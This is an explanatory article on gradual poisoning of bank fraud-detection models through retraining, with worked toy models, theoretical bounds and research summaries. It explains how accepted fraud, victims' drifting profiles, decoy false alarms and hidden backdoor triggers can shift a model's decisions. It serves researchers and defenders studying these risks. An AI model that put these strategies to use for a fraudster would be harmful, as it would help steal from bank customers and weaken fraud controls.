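# Gradual poisoning of fraud-detection models through periodic retraining

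## How do fraud-detection models learn, and why are they retrained?

Banks and payment firms use fraud-detection models to decide, while the customer waits, whether a payment should go through. A fraud-detection model is a statistical program that scores each transaction by how likely it is to be fraudulent. To train one, a firm runs an algorithm on past transactions, each labeled as fraudulent or legitimate, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until high scores fall mostly on the frauds. Customers and criminals both change their habits, so firms retrain their models on newer transactions.

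Retraining also gives criminals a way to influence a model through its training data, which is called poisoning. If a fraudulent payment goes through and nobody reports it, the firm's records still show it as legitimate, and the next model may learn from it. Gradual poisoning spreads the influence over several retrainings in small steps. Researchers often call it a boiling-frog attack, after the frog that supposedly fails to notice slowly warming water. Whether it works against a bank depends on how the bank scores payments, collects labels and picks its training data.

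### From a payment to a training example

When a customer sends €400 to a recipient she has never paid before, the system receives raw inputs: the amount, time, recipient, device and network address. These are not much use alone, because a €400 payment to a stranger is routine for one person and very unusual for another. So the system looks up her past transactions and computes customer profile features from them, such as the number of payments to the same recipient in 30 days (here zero) or the number of payments in the last ten minutes. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes aggregated features of this sort as the usual basis of fraud detection. Stripe's *AI for fraud detection* lists a customer's usual merchant categories, typical amounts, familiar devices and locations. Some features also use past fraud. *Adaptive Fraud Detection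 System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) computes each entity's recent fraud rate over four-week and eight-week windows, and the shorter window reacts faster to an attack.

Profile features change with every accepted payment, even without retraining. If the €400 payment goes through, the count of her previous payments to that recipient rises from zero to one, so the model receives slightly different input the next time she pays them.

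The model combines all these inputs into a score. Stripe's system assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023. The firm then compares the score with a threshold. It accepts the payment if the score is below the threshold, and otherwise blocks it, asks for further proof of identity or alerts a human investigator. Investigators are slow and expensive. Evidence from customers of the British bank Monzo, such as an invoice or a chat screenshot, used to wait for expert review, sometimes for hours, according to the bank's *Combining generative AI and predictive modelling to fight financial crime*.

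Setting the threshold is a business decision. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that thresholds are probably too loose if fraud and approval rates rise together, and probably too tight if approvals fall while fraud stays level. Other firms fix the share of transactions they intervene on. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payments company Ant International intervenes on the highest-scoring 0.5% of transactions, because every intervention adds friction for honest users.

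The firm labels a payment as fraud when the customer disputes it and gets the money back through a chargeback, sometimes months after the transaction. If nobody complains, the payment keeps its default label of "legitimate". A blocked payment produces no chargeback, since no money moved, and the firm may never find out whether the sender was honest. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) points out that this makes the evidence lopsided, because complaints tend to reveal missed fraud but the firm doesn't see how a wrongly blocked payment would have turned out.

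Ant International avoided this problem for eight weeks by letting three competing models score payments to small-business merchants without acting on the scores. Han and colleagues then measured how much of the fraud and chargebacks reported later fell within the 0.5% of payments each model scored as riskiest. The older model, a set of decision trees, caught 7.4%, and the best of the three caught 29.8%. Most of these payments came from users with no recorded history, which makes them unusually hard to judge. If the company had acted on only a realistic share of payments, most of the fraud in this business would have been accepted, and only a later report could have led to it being labelled as fraud in the training data.

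The cycle closes when the firm gathers labelled transactions from some past span, the training window, and fits the next model to them.

### Rare fraud and the measures of error

Fraud is rare, and this makes the most natural measure of a model close to useless. Suppose 100,000 payments arrive in a week and 1,000 of them, or 1%, are fraudulent. A model that accepts everything is right 99,000 times. It is 99% accurate and catches no fraud. Now suppose that a different model blocks 1,500 payments, with these results:

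| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 700 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Accepted | 300 | 98,200 | 98,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

This model is 98.9% accurate, but blocking nothing would be 99% accurate, so practitioners use other measures. Recall is the share of all fraud that the model catches, here 700 of 1,000, or 70%. Precision is the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent, here 700 of 1,500, or about 47%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that the model blocks, here 800 of 99,000, or about 0.8%. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. A fixed budget also limits recall. A firm that intervenes on 0.5% of these payments can stop at most 500 of the 1,000 frauds, however good its model is.

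Real fraud rates can be even lower. Stripe put fraud at roughly 1 payment in 1,000 and said its system wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments. In a million payments, that would mean about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments wrongly blocked. Even if the system caught every fraud, only about half of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent.

Damage to a model can go unnoticed for the same reason. If recall in the table fell from 70% to 35% and false positives stayed the same, accuracy would fall only from 98.9% to 98.55%.

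Because fraud is rare, an algorithm that only minimises its errors could end up accepting nearly everything, so developers often give fraudulent examples more weight. Han and colleagues set the weights so that fraudulent and legitimate examples count equally in total. With 1% fraud, each fraudulent example weighs 99 times as much as a legitimate one. Under this scheme, mislabelling a fraud as legitimate removes a heavily weighted example from the fraud class and adds a lightly weighted one to the legitimate class.

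### Concept drift

Write x for the features of a transaction and y for its true class, 1 if it is fraudulent and 0 if it is legitimate. The population of transactions at time t then has a joint distribution, which splits into two parts:

Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(x) · Pₜ(y | x)

The first part, P(x), describes what payments look like. The second, P(y | x), is the probability that a payment with features x is fraudulent, which the model is trained to estimate. Concept drift between two dates is a change in the joint distribution, caused by a change in one or both parts.

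P(x) alone changes every December. Customers make more and larger purchases from shops they have never used, but a €200 payment to an unfamiliar online shop is no more likely to be fraudulent than it was in October. The model's estimate for such a payment can still be right, but the shift causes problems because more legitimate payments cross the threshold. The model also has to score many payments of a kind that was scarce in its training data, where its estimates are least reliable.

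A new scam can change P(y | x). For example, a bank's customers might make 10,000 evening transfers of about €900 to new recipients each month, of which 20, or 0.2%, are fraudulent. If a gang then starts a telephone scam that persuades victims to make 400 more such transfers each month, the fraud rate rises to 420 in 10,400, or about 4%. A model trained before the scam still scores these payments as if the rate were 0.2%, so it underestimates the risk by a factor of about twenty.

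P(x) also changed slightly in that example, since this type of payment became 4% more common. A check on the inputs alone could easily miss such a small change, which is one of the difficulties for drift detectors. The important change is in P(y | x), and detecting it requires labels.

*Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* tracks drift in the overall fraud rate, P(Y), and the typical appearance of each class, P(X | Y), alongside P(Y | X). The same joint distribution also equals P(Y) · P(X | Y), so these two terms are another way to describe the same drift. This form is often more natural for a fraud team because criminals directly control how much fraud there is and what it looks like.

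### What a firm loses by standing still

In work done partly at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Tan and colleagues measured how much retraining improves a fraud-detection model. They replayed nine weeks of production payments in chronological order, using two copies of a decision-tree model called CatBoost. They left one copy unchanged and retrained the other monthly on outcomes at least two weeks old. Each copy blocked the 5% of payments with the highest scores. The retrained copy had 4.2 percentage points more precision and 4.1 points more recall, which means it caught about 33 more of the 813 frauds among the 16,140 test transactions.

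Results varied widely around the average. In week eight a coordinated burst of 206 low-value frauds arrived, and on these the retrained copy gained 9.2 points of recall. Both copies still missed much of the burst, because both were trained before the pattern appeared. On a separate group of 55 high-value frauds, the retrained copy's recall was 3.7 points lower, a difference of about two frauds. The comparison has no confidence interval, and nine weeks allowed only about two monthly retrainings. The researchers also kept every fraud but only a sample of the legitimate payments, so the precision figure does not apply to live traffic. The result supports the common view that a model loses a few points of detection within a couple of months if it isn't retrained, but not the idea that each retraining helps against every kind of fraud.

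### Update policies

A firm's update policy determines when it retrains its model, which data it uses and how it weights them. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) distinguishes two designs. In incremental updating, the system adjusts the model slightly with each new observation. In periodic retraining, the system stores new data in a buffer and fits a fresh model, either after a fixed interval or when performance falls below a set level.

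*When to Retrain* (2026) reports that production teams commonly retrain models on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when more sophisticated approaches do better. Its opening example is a fraud model whose error rate rises 5% in an afternoon. The team can retrain immediately, wait for stronger evidence, or wait for next week's scheduled retraining. In each case, the old model keeps making decisions until the new one is ready.

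Retraining can be triggered by a measurement instead of a fixed schedule. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a system for managing risk in online commerce that retrains when a seven-day rolling measure of its performance falls 5% below the level after the last update. *ChequeMark* (2026), on fraud in business deposits, proposes alerts when a 30-day average of performance falls by more than 5% or when a statistical test shows that important features have shifted. Staff would approve each retraining, which would use 12 months of labelled data. This pipeline is still only a proposal, and the paper warns that frequent retraining can itself degrade a model as shifts accumulate.

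Retraining also involves choosing which transactions to train on. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) contrasts a sliding window, which drops old transactions as new ones arrive, with full-history retraining, which keeps them all. Recency weighting is a middle option that keeps old transactions but counts them less. If a transaction's weight halves every 30 days, all past transactions together count as much as about 43 days of new ones. Short windows and steep weights let a model adapt quickly to new fraud, but they also give recent transactions more influence on the next model, regardless of who made them.

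Cash App, an American payment service, treats the timing as a problem of cost. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* summarises a method that members of its risk team and academic colleagues published in 2025. In slightly simplified notation, the cost of a schedule over T periods is

C = α · n + L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T

where n is the number of retrainings, α is the price of one retraining in units of lost performance, and Lₜ is the expected loss in period t from whichever model is then in use. Suppose that the loss is zero for a new model and grows by one unit a week, and that α is 8. Retraining every four weeks costs 3.5 units a week on average. Retraining every two weeks costs 4.5, and so does retraining every eight. Faster drift makes the best interval shorter. In practice nobody knows the future losses, so the method forecasts them from past performance and compares retraining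 with waiting at a deliberately cautious estimate of the cost.

This is a sensible way to spend an engineering budget, but it depends on the firm's measured losses, which exclude fraud that nobody reports.

### How often firms actually retrain

The most definite public statements about how often models are retrained are old. In 2018 Stripe announced that it would train and evaluate new models daily, as reported in Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. In March 2021 it still advertised infrastructure that let it retrain models every day, including models customised for a single business. By about 2023 its engineers had cut training time by over 85%, to less than two hours, so computing time was hardly an obstacle to daily retraining.

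More recent statements are vaguer. Stripe's *custom fraud models* documentation, as of May 2026, says that models will be retrained as a business's products, customers and fraud patterns change, but gives no interval. Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout*, which described the models as "always improving" in July 2026, doesn't give one either. Cash App's 2025 account explains how to choose a schedule without disclosing its own. Han and colleagues at Ant International say that the earlier production model was refitted repeatedly, but they don't say how often. The closest thing to a specific interval from 2026 is the monthly schedule that Tan and colleagues chose for an experiment "to reflect production adaptation", but Coinbase doesn't disclose there how often it retrains its production models.

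Outsiders do not know how often these firms now retrain their models. The daily schedule of 2018 may no longer hold, and it may never have been typical of banks. The interval matters for gradual poisoning because it determines how many steps an attacker gets and how large each can be. With a 90-day training window, each retraining replaces about 1% of the data on a daily schedule and about a third on a monthly one.

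### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means getting a fraudulent transaction past the current model. A slower form is account warming, which Han and colleagues describe as building up routine-looking activity before misusing an account. Warming changes the customer's profile features but not the model, whereas poisoning changes the model through the firm's training data. The same accepted payment can contribute to both, first as part of the customer's history and later as part of the training set.

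Researchers also sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the target model completely, including its internal numbers. A grey-box attacker knows some details, such as the features or the type of model. A black-box attacker knows nothing in advance and must learn from the model's decisions, for instance by building a surrogate model that imitates them. Attackers rarely have complete knowledge outside the laboratory, so white-box results are best read as a worst case.

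Researchers disagree about whether poisoning is a practical threat to payments. Laishram and Phoha argue that retraining opens an attack surface because the new data come from an environment that an adversary can influence. Their experiments use images of handwritten digits rather than payment data, and a white-box attacker who adds between 25 and 125 poisoned examples to 2,500 clean ones, or 1% to 5% of the clean data. At a fraud rate of 1 in 1,000, even 1% would be ten times all the fraud that a payment firm handles. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that the threat is practical. They argue that training sets are not generally accessible, and that production systems process so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to inject enough to affect training.

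That objection is strong against an attempt to shift a model's behaviour on all payments, but weaker when the attacker needs only one narrow kind of payment to pass. In the evening-transfer example, if no victim of the scam ever complained, all 400 scam payments would be labelled "legitimate". They would be a negligible part of everything the bank processes but almost 4% of the examples of that kind. The real fraud rate among those transfers would be 4%, while the rate in the bank's records would fall slightly, from 0.20% to 0.19%.

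## How can accepted fraud change what the next model learns?

An attacker who wants to change how the model scores a narrow group of payments starts with one fraud that the bank accepts. Suppose a thief gets into a customer's online banking and sends €300 to an account the thief controls. The model scores the payment below the blocking threshold and the bank executes it. If the customer doesn't notice, the payment keeps its default label of "legitimate". The next retraining uses it as an example of honest behaviour, so the new model gives similar payments slightly lower scores. A €330 payment that the old model would have blocked may now go through, get the same label and lower the following model's scores a little further.

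In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated poisoning through retraining, using data from an Italian bank. They believe theirs is the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. Their attacker first gets a round of frauds past the model (the evasion phase), then waits for each retraining and tries larger sums (the poisoning phase). Each accepted fraud brings in money immediately and also becomes a mislabelled training example. Poisoning therefore adds no separate expense, although starting with small sums means the attacker steals less at first.

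The loop can break in several places. The model may block the payment, the customer may report it before retraining, or the bank may leave it out of the training data. Even if the payment is included, one example among hundreds of thousands may have no measurable effect. Paladini and colleagues assume that a victim is protected only when the model flags a fraud, because bank staff usually review only flagged payments. In their study, victims never complain on their own, which favours the attacker because a late complaint could still correct the label.

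The attack has to be gradual because the bank takes its examples of legitimate behaviour from transactions the current model accepted. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes the same constraint for a detector that learns the normal readings of industrial sensors. Only readings that raise no alert enter the next training set, so the attacker has to keep each change small enough to pass the current detector. An attacker who doesn't know the retraining schedule also has to inject readings repeatedly. This is less of a burden for a fraudster, who already has a financial reason to repeat the fraud.

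### What the attacker controls

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, distinguish permission to "append" data from permission to "write" it. An attacker with append permission can add new records, as anyone who makes a payment does, but can't edit existing ones. This is enough to poison a model that retrains on its own inputs, whereas poisoning the initial training requires access to the dataset, as *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) explains.

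The attacker in the Italian simulations controls some customers' accounts, for example through malware that reveals the victims' past payments and lets the attacker submit new ones in their names. For each victim, the attacker chooses the number, timing and size of the payments. The attacker has less choice of recipient, because the money has to reach an account the attacker can collect it from.

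The bank runs the training code, holds the other customers' records, assigns the labels and calculates the customer profile features. Because the bank calculates these features, even an attacker who knows exactly which combination would get a low score still has to find a real sequence of payments that produces it.

Many laboratory attacks are easier because the attacker sets the labels directly. Laishram and Phoha, for instance, studied attacks that insert mislabeled examples. A fraudster gets a wrong label only if the bank accepts the payment and nobody reports it in time.

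Paladini and colleagues also give their attacker a set of real bank transfers to train a surrogate model, though they concede that such data are hard to obtain because banks don't publish them. A surrogate helps the attacker choose payments that the bank's model will accept, but fraud can contaminate the training data without one. Any unreported fraud does so, even if the thief knows nothing about machine learning, so a bank could suffer some of the effects of poisoning without anyone intending it.

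### Profiles, parameters and baselines

Accepted fraud can change the customer's profile, the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and any threshold or baseline that the bank recalculates from recent data.

The profile changes first, as it did after the €400 payment to a new recipient. *AdvBench*, Biarese's master's thesis on attacks against fraud-detection models, describes profile features such as the gap between a new payment and the customer's recent average.

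Suppose a customer made ten payments averaging €100 in the past 30 days, and the model blocks anything more than €50 above her 30-day average, so her limit is €150. A thief sends €150 from her account. This raises her average to about €104.50 and her limit to about €154.50, and the thief's account is no longer a new recipient. The bank hasn't retrained the model or changed the €50 rule; the limit rose because her average did. The effect applies only to her account, and it fades when the payment drops out of the 30-day window.

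The parameters change only when the bank retrains. Biarese contrasts systems that use one model for all customers with systems that keep a separate model for each. Changing a shared model's parameters can affect customers whose accounts the thief never touched. When each customer has her own model, its parameters largely summarize her history, so they differ little from her profile.

Recalculated thresholds and baselines can move even if the bank never retrains the model. Suppose a drift detector raises an alarm when the average payment is more than 10% higher than in the previous month. An increase of 8% a month never triggers it, even though the average is 59% higher after six months. If the bank had kept the original month as its reference, the alarm would have gone off in the second month.

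Accepted fraud amounts can grow because the victims' profiles have changed, even if the model's parameters have not. In a typical simulation, the attacker commits frauds for several weeks while the model periodically retrains, and the accepted amounts grow. The victims' profiles also fill up with fraudulent payments during those weeks, so a model that never retrained might have accepted the larger amounts too. Biarese separates evasion from poisoning by time, stopping the evasion simulation before the model's first update and continuing the poisoning simulation past it. The longer simulation also gives the attacker more opportunities to steal and more history to build up, so a larger total theft does not prove that poisoned training data caused the increase.

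A better comparison is to feed the same payments and the same evolving profiles to a frozen copy of the model and a retrained copy. Any difference between their decisions then comes from retraining. If both copies accept the larger fraud, the profile is enough to explain it. Researchers can also test payments on accounts that the attacker never used, where the profiles are clean. The distinction also matters for repairs, because deleting the frauds from a customer's history corrects her profile immediately, but the shared model keeps what it learned from them until the bank retrains or replaces it.

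### A toy model of the loop

A very simple detector shows how far accepted fraud can shift a model over repeated retraining. The detector learns one number, the centre, and accepts any payment up to the centre plus a fixed margin r. At each retraining, it resets the centre to the average of the payments accepted since the previous retraining.

Suppose that honest payments average €100 and r is €50, so the detector starts by accepting payments up to €150. An attacker then supplies a share a of all accepted payments and places each of them exactly at the limit. Write d(t) for the displacement, meaning how far the centre has moved above €100 after t retrainings. The attacker's payments lie d(t) + r above the honest average and the honest payments lie, on average, zero above it. The new centre is the average of the two groups, weighted by their shares:

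d(t+1) = a · (d(t) + r) + (1 − a) · 0 = a(d(t) + r)

The movement stops when d(t+1) equals d(t), which happens at

d = ar / (1 − a)

These are the displacements for four different shares, in euros:

| Attacker's share | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | Limit | Largest payment accepted in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 150.51 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 5.50 | 5.55 | 5.56 | 155.56 |
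| 50% | 25.00 | 37.50 | 43.75 | 50.00 | 200.00 |
| 90% | 45.00 | 85.50 | 121.95 | 450.00 | 600.00 |

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data achieves 90% of the total possible movement in the first retraining, and each further step is a tenth of the one before. Repeated retraining adds much more movement only if the attacker supplies a large share of the data, and even an attacker who supplies half of all accepted payments can move the centre by no more than r. Kloft and Laskov prove a limit of the same form for a more general detector with many features.

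The fraction a/(1 − a) in this limit is the number of the attacker's payments for each honest one, so the centre moves by that ratio times r. In the earlier example, a gang added 400 scam payments to 10,000 honest evening transfers. The ratio is 0.04, so with r at €50 the centre would move by €2. This supports Lunghi and colleagues' doubt that fraudsters can inject enough payments to matter.

If one customer makes ten payments a month and a thief adds five, the ratio is 0.5 and the displacement approaches €25. Her 30-day average is also a centre of this kind, recalculated after every payment instead of at each retraining, so the same arithmetic applies to her profile as to the model. But the attacker's share of one customer's history can be hundreds of times larger than their share of the bank's training data. If a simulated attacker gets steadily larger payments accepted from a few victims'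 accounts, the victims' profiles are the more likely explanation until a test with the model frozen rules that out.

The reassuring limit depends on the margin r staying fixed. Suppose instead that the bank resets the margin at each retraining to three standard deviations of the accepted payments (the standard deviation measures how widely they spread around their average). If honest payments have a standard deviation s of about €16.67, the margin still starts at €50. But payments at the limit now raise the spread as well as the average. Write u(t) for the height of the acceptance limit above the honest average. Then

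u(t+1) = a · u(t) + 3 · √[(1 − a)(s² + a · u(t)²)]

and for shares below 10% it settles at

u = 3s / √(1 − 10a)

When the attacker's share is 5%, the largest accepted payment reaches about €171, compared with about €153 under the fixed margin. At 10% or more, it keeps rising with every retraining and never levels off, because at most a tenth of any set of values can lie three or more standard deviations above the set's average. Once the attacker supplies that much, the recalculated limit is always above their latest payments, so larger ones can get through. Few banks would rely on such a crude rule, but it shows that recalculating a threshold from recent data can do more harm than relearning the centre.

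### What the toy leaves out

The toy detector differs from a bank's system in ways that matter, and some of them favour the attacker.

- It has one feature and one average. Decision trees divide payments into many small groups and estimate the risk in each, so the attacker's share within a group matters more than their share overall.
- It gives the attacker perfect aim. A real fraudster doesn't know exactly where the limit is. Payments below it move the centre less, and a payment above it may lead the bank to suspend the account.
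- It accepts every honest payment, whatever happens to the centre. Kloft and Laskov drop this assumption in the later part of their analysis. Their detector accepts only points within a fixed distance of the centre on every side, so as the centre moves, it begins to reject honest points on the far side. That raises the attacker's share of what remains and speeds up the attack, unless the bank stops it because of the false alarms.
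- It remembers only the latest period. A longer training window slows each step, but if the attacker keeps up the same share for long enough, the centre reaches the same limit.
- Honest behaviour never changes. In practice people's payments also grow with inflation or in December, which makes a small displacement harder to notice.
- Nobody reports anything, and the toy never learns from fraud.

The last omission hides what may be the more common kind of damage, which is that the model fails to become stricter. A fraud-detection model learns from examples of fraud as well as of legitimate payments. If no victim of the evening-transfer scam complained, the retrained model would be hardly more tolerant than the old one, but it would lack the fraud examples it needed to become stricter.

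Comparing the retrained model with a frozen copy wouldn't reveal this failure, because both would accept the scam. Researchers would need a third copy, trained on the correct labels, to measure how much the missing reports had reduced detection. They can do this in a simulation because they planted the frauds and know which payments are fraudulent. A bank would have to investigate a sample of its accepted payments to approximate this comparison.

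### Causing false alarms

An attacker could try to make a model's alarms useless instead of teaching it to accept more fraud. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send large amounts of junk data until the false alarms force the operator to switch the detector off. They call this a "red herring" attack and leave it out of their analysis. An attacker targeting a bank would try to make staff loosen the threshold.

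The model in the earlier table blocks 1,500 payments in a week, 700 of them fraudulent. If an attacker adds 1,500 harmless payments that look suspicious, the model blocks 3,000. It still catches the same 700 frauds, but its precision drops from 47% to 23% and the investigators have twice as much work. A manager who sees only those figures might reasonably conclude that the model has become too strict.

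In some firms, the threshold would rise without anyone deciding to raise it. A firm that always intervenes on the riskiest 0.5% of payments, and recalculates the threshold from recent scores, intervenes on about 500 of every 100,000 payments. If decoys take up 200 of those places, the threshold rises and about 200 other payments go through that the firm would otherwise have stopped.

The decoys may also reach the training data. When investigators clear these suspicious-looking payments, they label them as legitimate, which gives the next model evidence that similar payments are harmless. Because the labels are correct, checking them for errors would not reveal the problem.

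This route has a serious disadvantage for the attacker. Gradual poisoning works by staying below the threshold, but every decoy has to cross it, which can draw scrutiny to the account behind it. In the simulations by Paladini and colleagues, one flagged payment is enough to put an account on hold. An attacker would need many disposable accounts, and the bank might notice that they had something in common.

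False alarms can also help the defender. In one design that Kloft and Laskov analyse, the system restores a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning when false alarms exceed a set rate. This limits how far an attacker can move the detector. But someone who can cause false alarms at will could use this design to keep the detector from adapting to new behaviour.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. If F is a fraud-detection model and T adds the trigger to a transaction x, the attacker wants F(T(x)) to be "legitimate" for every x, and wants the model to behave as before when the trigger is absent. Gradual poisoning, by contrast, makes the model more likely to accept some kind of payment no matter who sends it.

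*CatBack* (2025), which studies backdoors in models for tabular data, lists three ways to plant one: adding poisoned examples to the training data, changing the training code, or editing the model's parameters after training. The last two require access that an ordinary fraudster doesn't have. A fraudster could more plausibly add examples, but experiments of this kind usually let the attacker choose both the features and the labels.

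*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2024) is the work closest to banking. It uses models trained on bank clients' transaction histories, written as sequences of merchant category codes, which identify the type of business where a client spent money. The models predicted whether a client would leave the bank, which of two age groups the client belonged to, or whether the client was married. They were not trained to detect fraud.

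The researchers tried several ways of planting a trigger. In the simplest, they added rare merchant codes to the end of 10% of the training sequences and reversed those sequences' labels. In another, they started from a clean model and changed only the internal numbers that represent the rare codes. They also built a model with three outputs, one for the normal prediction, one for the attacker's, and one that detects the trigger and determines which prediction the model returns. An attacker would need to control the training data, the parameters or the design of the model, so the threat comes more from an insider or a supplier than from someone making payments.

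The attack was meant to pass a check that a bank might run before replacing a model, in which staff compare the old and new models' answers on held-out data. In one comparison covering all three tasks and four types of neural network, the poisoned and clean models had the same accuracy on ordinary sequences, to three decimal places. The triggers were less reliable, producing the attacker's chosen answer in 82% to 86% of cases for marital status but in only 41% for one of the models that predicted who would leave. That trigger had very little effect, because the chosen answer was always the wrong one and the clean version of the model was already wrong about 38% of the time. All the clean models were weak, with accuracies between 55% and 64% on tasks where guessing would give about 50%. The results show that a backdoor can survive a comparison of ordinary predictions, but they are poor evidence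 about accurate fraud-detection models, for which the classes are also far from balanced.

Periodic retraining gives an insider repeated opportunities to poison the model. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from insurance, points out that an attacker can add a backdoor during a model update as well as during initial training, and that altering the data of a single branch could be enough. A bank that combines records from many branches or partner firms has to trust all of them each time it retrains. The study also notes that deleting duplicate records could impede an attack that inserts identical copies.

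An attacker may not need access to the labels. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Pleiter and colleagues report planting strong backdoors in transformer networks and in XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, and one version of the attack left all the labels unchanged. In principle, this brings backdoors closer to what a fraudster could attempt with genuine, harmless payments that the bank labels correctly. But the attacker still has to put the trigger into the features of the training records, and a bank customer can set only a few of these directly, mainly the amount and the time. The bank calculates most of the others from the customer's history.

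## How far can a patient attacker move a model?

A fraudster who can't access a bank's training code or its labels can still keep making payments for months. Against the toy detector, this achieved little unless the attacker supplied a large share of the data. Researchers have studied how far such attacks can move a model, using proofs and experiments on detectors that protect web servers, computer networks and a water plant. Their answers differ widely, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much of the training data the attacker ends up supplying.

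### Dragging a centre

Kloft and Laskov doubted that experiments alone could show how far an attacker can move a model, because a security guarantee has to cover every possible attack, not just those somebody has tried. So they took one simple detector, worked out the best possible attack on it and calculated how far that attack could move the detector. Like the toy detector, theirs accepts any point within a fixed distance r of the centre of its training data, but it can have any number of features.

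They assumed that the detector starts from clean data, learns only from points it accepts, and never changes the distance r. They argued that operators usually tune r by hand, and that relearning it would give attackers a second thing to poison. They also assumed that the attacker can only append data but always knows the algorithm, the training data and the current centre. This is plausible for network traffic, because someone who eavesdrops on the protected application sees roughly the data that the detector learns from. A fraudster has no comparable view of a bank's transactions.

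Under these rules, the best attack places every point at the acceptance limit, on the straight line from the centre towards the target. Kloft and Laskov measured the attack's progress as the centre's displacement D in units of the radius r, so D = 1 means the centre has moved by one radius.

They first let the attacker supply every new point. How fast the centre then moves depends on what the detector forgets. If it keeps everything it has ever accepted, i attack points added to n original ones give

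D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

because each new point counts for less as the data pile up. Nelson and Joseph had already found in 2006 that the attacker's effort grows exponentially in this case. If the detector instead keeps its memory at n points, and makes room by discarding a random point or an average one, the displacement is

D = i/n

(on average, for random discarding). With 10,000 points in the detector's original training data, the attacker needs this many points to reach a given displacement:

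| Displacement in radii | Detector keeps everything (at least) | Detector keeps 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,487 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 17,183 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 63,891 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 1,474,132 | 50,000 |

A long memory makes it hard for an attacker to move the model far, but does little to prevent small movements. It also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes in behaviour, which defeats the purpose of retraining.

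Banks that use a sliding window discard the oldest data. The centre still moves linearly under this rule, but by the same arithmetic it moves about twice as fast in the long run as it does when an average point is discarded. Kloft and Laskov treat the two rules as essentially equivalent. However, once the attacker's points fill the window, the oldest one lies a full radius behind the centre, so removing it pushes the centre forward as much as adding the new point does.

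Kloft and Laskov also examined a more promising rule, which keeps the data varied by discarding the stored point nearest to the new one. They simulated 500 attack points against a detector with 100 stored points, using between 2 and 100 features. The centre still moved linearly, and it moved faster with more features. With many features, this rule did worse than discarding an average point.

No fraudster supplies all of a bank's new data, so the more relevant result is the one for an attacker who supplies a share ν of it. For a detector that discards average points, the expected displacement after i new points, honest and malicious together, is

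E(D) = (1 − c) · ν / (1 − ν), where c = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i

The factor c starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as data arrive, so the displacement approaches a limit of ν/(1 − ν) radii. This is the same as the toy detector's limit of ar/(1 − a), with the share written as ν and the distance measured in radii instead of euros.

This detector differs from the toy detector only in how long the centre takes to move. With 10,000 stored points and a 10% attacker share, it takes in about 25,600 new points, about 2,560 of them from the attacker, before the centre covers 90% of the distance. The toy detector got there in one retraining because it discarded all its old data each time.

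The formula also implies that an attacker must supply D/(1 + D) of all the data to move the centre by D radii. That is half the data for one radius and two thirds for two, and waiting longer doesn't reduce these shares. Kloft and Laskov report that tests on recorded web traffic and real exploits closely matched their calculated limits. Their calculation, like the toy one, assumes that the detector never rejects an honest point.

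### Learning from one batch after another

A centre and a radius are much simpler than a modern model. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models with many parameters that learn from a sequence of data batches, which they call tasks. The model never sees the old batches again. At each update, training picks the parameters w that minimise

(average error on batch t) + ½ ‖w − w₍ₜ₋₁₎‖²

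where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters. The defender chooses how heavily the penalty counts in each direction, through a matrix H. A light penalty lets the model learn quickly from the new batch. An infinitely heavy one freezes it.

The adversary knows the current model and data, and adds a perturbation to some of the batches. Hu and Duan classify attacks by how the adversary's effort grows as the total number of batches, T, increases:

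- An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned batches grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if it stays below some fixed number.
- It is unbounded if the permitted size of each perturbation (its expected square) grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- It is shifted if the perturbations push in some direction on average, and non-shifted if they average out to zero.

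The contest is a zero-sum game. At each step the adversary picks the perturbation that maximises the model's excess error over everything it has been asked to learn so far, and the defender picks H to minimise that maximum. Hu and Duan call a type of attack defensible if they can prove that the excess error still shrinks to zero as batches accumulate. They reach these conclusions:

| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Does the error provably vanish? |
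|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, if the defender checks consecutive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, and faster with a suitable H |

A one-parameter model is enough to prove both negative results. Suppose the model estimates an unknown number from noisy readings, and each update mixes the old estimate, with weight k, and the new reading, with weight 1 − k. The adversary adds the same amount Δ to every reading. If the defender keeps k so high that the starting estimate never loses its influence, the initial error persists even without an attack. Otherwise, the average error settles at Δ. No choice of weights avoids both problems, because the defender can't tell a false shift from a real one.

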